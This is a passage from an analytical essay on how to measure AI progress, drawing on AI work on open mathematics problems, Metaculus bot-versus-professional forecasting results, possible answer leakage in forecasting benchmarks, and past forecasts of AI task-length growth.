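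A larger gap in the evidence is that failures go unreported. OpenAI tried its model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but did not say how many. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 300 open problems. It will solve three on average and has a 95% chance of solving at least one. The announcement would look the same as one from a much stronger model that had tried only five. Wood also points out that readers do not see how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Experts have to spend time finding those errors.

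OpenAI later measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing power. The measurement is useful, but OpenAI chose the problem because a model had already solved it, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well the models solve other problems.

The cost of a success is also hard to establish. The 3SUM session would have cost $800 at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's internal model may cost far more to run, and the $800 excludes sessions that found nothing. If one session in a hundred produced such a result, the cost per result would be $80,000.

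Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, because programs such as Isabelle and Lean can confirm a proof line by line. No program can do the same for a business plan or a research proposal.

Finally, a list of successes gives no growth rate, because

**number of successes = problems attempted × success rate**

If companies try ten times as many problems, they will announce about ten times as many solutions even if their models don't improve. Daniel Litt, who also checked the unit distance proof, observes that the best autonomous results have come from going through whole lists of problems. The results from May to November therefore show a high level of ability, but not how fast it is rising.

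### A study that could measure the pace

Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, had unintentionally set up part of a better test. On 16 April he posted a list of ten leading Erdős problems to show that not all of them were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually, and within five weeks it had resolved one, the unit distance conjecture. Because an outsider chose the list in advance, AI's successes can be counted out of ten. But Bloom set no budget or deadline, and nobody recorded the failed attempts.

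Two existing tests, FrontierMath Erdős and First Proof, come closer. FrontierMath Erdős has 68 open problems and equal budgets. First Proof uses research problems that models have not seen, and mathematicians from Stanford, Berkeley, Austin and Harvard edit it. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best AI scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof's second batch, below the standard of top mathematicians. *First Proof, Second Batch* (Harvard CMSA, 2026) lists the presentation of these results for 10 June, three weeks after the unit distance announcement.

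To measure growth, researchers would register the problem list, the budget per problem and the deadline before running any model, and then publish every attempt. They would repeat this with each new generation of models. But they would have to drop solved problems from the list, because the solutions soon enter the training data. The next model would then be tested only on problems the last one failed to solve, so its success rate may fall even if it is better.

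Researchers could avoid this by splitting the list at random beforehand. When a new model appears, they would give it and its predecessor the same unused part of the list and the same budget. The list would also have to be long, because a rise from two solved problems to six out of 68 could still be luck, while the same rise in the success rate on several hundred problems would clearly not be.

### Forecasting contests

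A question about the future cannot be contaminated in the usual sense, because its answer does not exist yet. The forecasting site Metaculus uses such questions to compare AI systems, or bots, with people. In early 2026, for example, it asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

In its most careful comparison, Metaculus sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots, and combines the forecasts within each team. It picks the bots by their results on separate questions, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. Scores depend on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead is equivalent to giving the actual outcome about 61% when the other team gave it 50%.

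| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The first five rows come from Metaculus. The last score is from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and its interval is approximate, derived from his reported p-value of 0.935. The gap shrank by 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, with a margin of error of about 9, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The further change in summer is too small to mean anything. Bots have not overtaken the best people, since four of the ten professionals each beat every bot that summer.

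The contest results mix the effects of better models and greater spending. The winning bot in spring 2026 ran several research services in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. Metaculus also enters simple bots that all use the same prompt, which isolates the effect of the model. Among these, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 and the older o3 scored 8.5, a difference well within the margins of error. One of the simple bots won the whole bot contest in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. Much of the recent gain may therefore come from the software around the models and the computing power it uses.

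Bots have made a similar rise in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. The best bot came 25th in the cup that ended in mid-2025 and eighth in the next one, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a bot came third in spring 2026. AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

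A cup is weaker evidence than the team comparison. In 2025 Wilson, who runs Metaculus's comparisons, warned that the cup had only 60 questions, that most entrants were amateurs, and that it awarded points for answering more questions, which favours machines. The best bot's result also overstates how well a typical bot does. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring cup, but also 33rd of the 54 who had answered most of the questions.

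### How an answer could still leak

Waiting for events is slow, so some researchers test models on events that have already happened. But a model may have learned the outcome in training, or a web search may turn up a page written after the event. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, examined a sample of one model's searches and found no terms that suggested knowledge of later events. It could not rule out that a more recently trained model has a subtler advantage, because it knows the news of the period better and can search more precisely.

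In live contests, a bot can score well without any judgement of its own by repeating a betting market's estimate, such as a 70% chance that an event will happen. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises this objection to ForecastBench. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found leading AI about level with elite human forecasters, or "superforecasters", on that test. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is sound. It also cites professional forecasters' large leads at Metaculus, but the 2026 seasons no longer show them.

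Most contest questions also resolve within months. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. He thinks researchers still have to find out how well it answers other kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Forecasts of AI progress

People have also made dated forecasts about AI itself. On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted the length of the software tasks that the best model would complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours. On 5 March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she called her January forecast much too conservative and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

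METR's November update put the leading models at about 40 hours, or a working week, which is at the top of Cotra's January range and less than half of her March figure. If the length doubles every 3.6 months, 40 hours in September becomes about 80 by the end of December. Her first forecast was therefore too slow, and her correction may turn out slightly too fast, although METR changed its tasks in between. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra kept her estimate of a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research without people by the end of 2026. She thought this unlikely, but no longer saw a trend that ruled it out.

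In May, Gowers forecast that AI mathematics was not about to plateau, and that AI would soon solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than expected. Results over the next six months supported his forecast. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had written in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people, reversed his view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). He now works with a company that makes forecasting bots.

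Other forecasts predicted change too early. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. A decade later AI has changed radiologists' work without replacing them, according to a report in AI Forecast Ledger's digest for August 2026. The digest also describes Meta's abandoned plan to reorganise around AI agents and cut some teams by 60%. Both errors were about whole jobs, while the forecasts that proved too slow were about tasks with a clear measure of success. That fits the gap between test scores and real work, though a few cases cannot establish a pattern.

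Surveys are less open to the charge of picking memorable cases. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts about many future developments, and later scored their answers. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in time. In February 2026 the institute published a survey asking superforecasters when AI would match them at forecasting. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary made the superforecasters sound too bullish. Five months later, the institute reported that AI had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench.

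### What a sceptic should have expected

The sceptical explanations also imply forecasts for 2026. In November 2025 the best model could complete tasks about five hours long half the time. If that length had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 13 hours by September 2026. Someone who expected progress to level off should have predicted less, perhaps 8 hours if the growth rate halved. The actual figure was about 40 hours. Such a sceptic should also have expected famous open problems to remain unsolved through the year and the bot team to stay well behind the professionals, as it had in every season up to mid-2025. All three predictions would have been wrong. A narrower forecast, that no model would meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees by November, would have been right.

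The four biggest spenders raised their budgets by about three-quarters in 2026, so the forecast that a funding limit would make the largest companies hold back that year was wrong. The claim behind the forecast, that progress slows once budgets stop growing, remains untested because budgets kept growing. A sceptic could put that claim on record now by stating how far spending must fall, which measure of progress should slow, and by what date.
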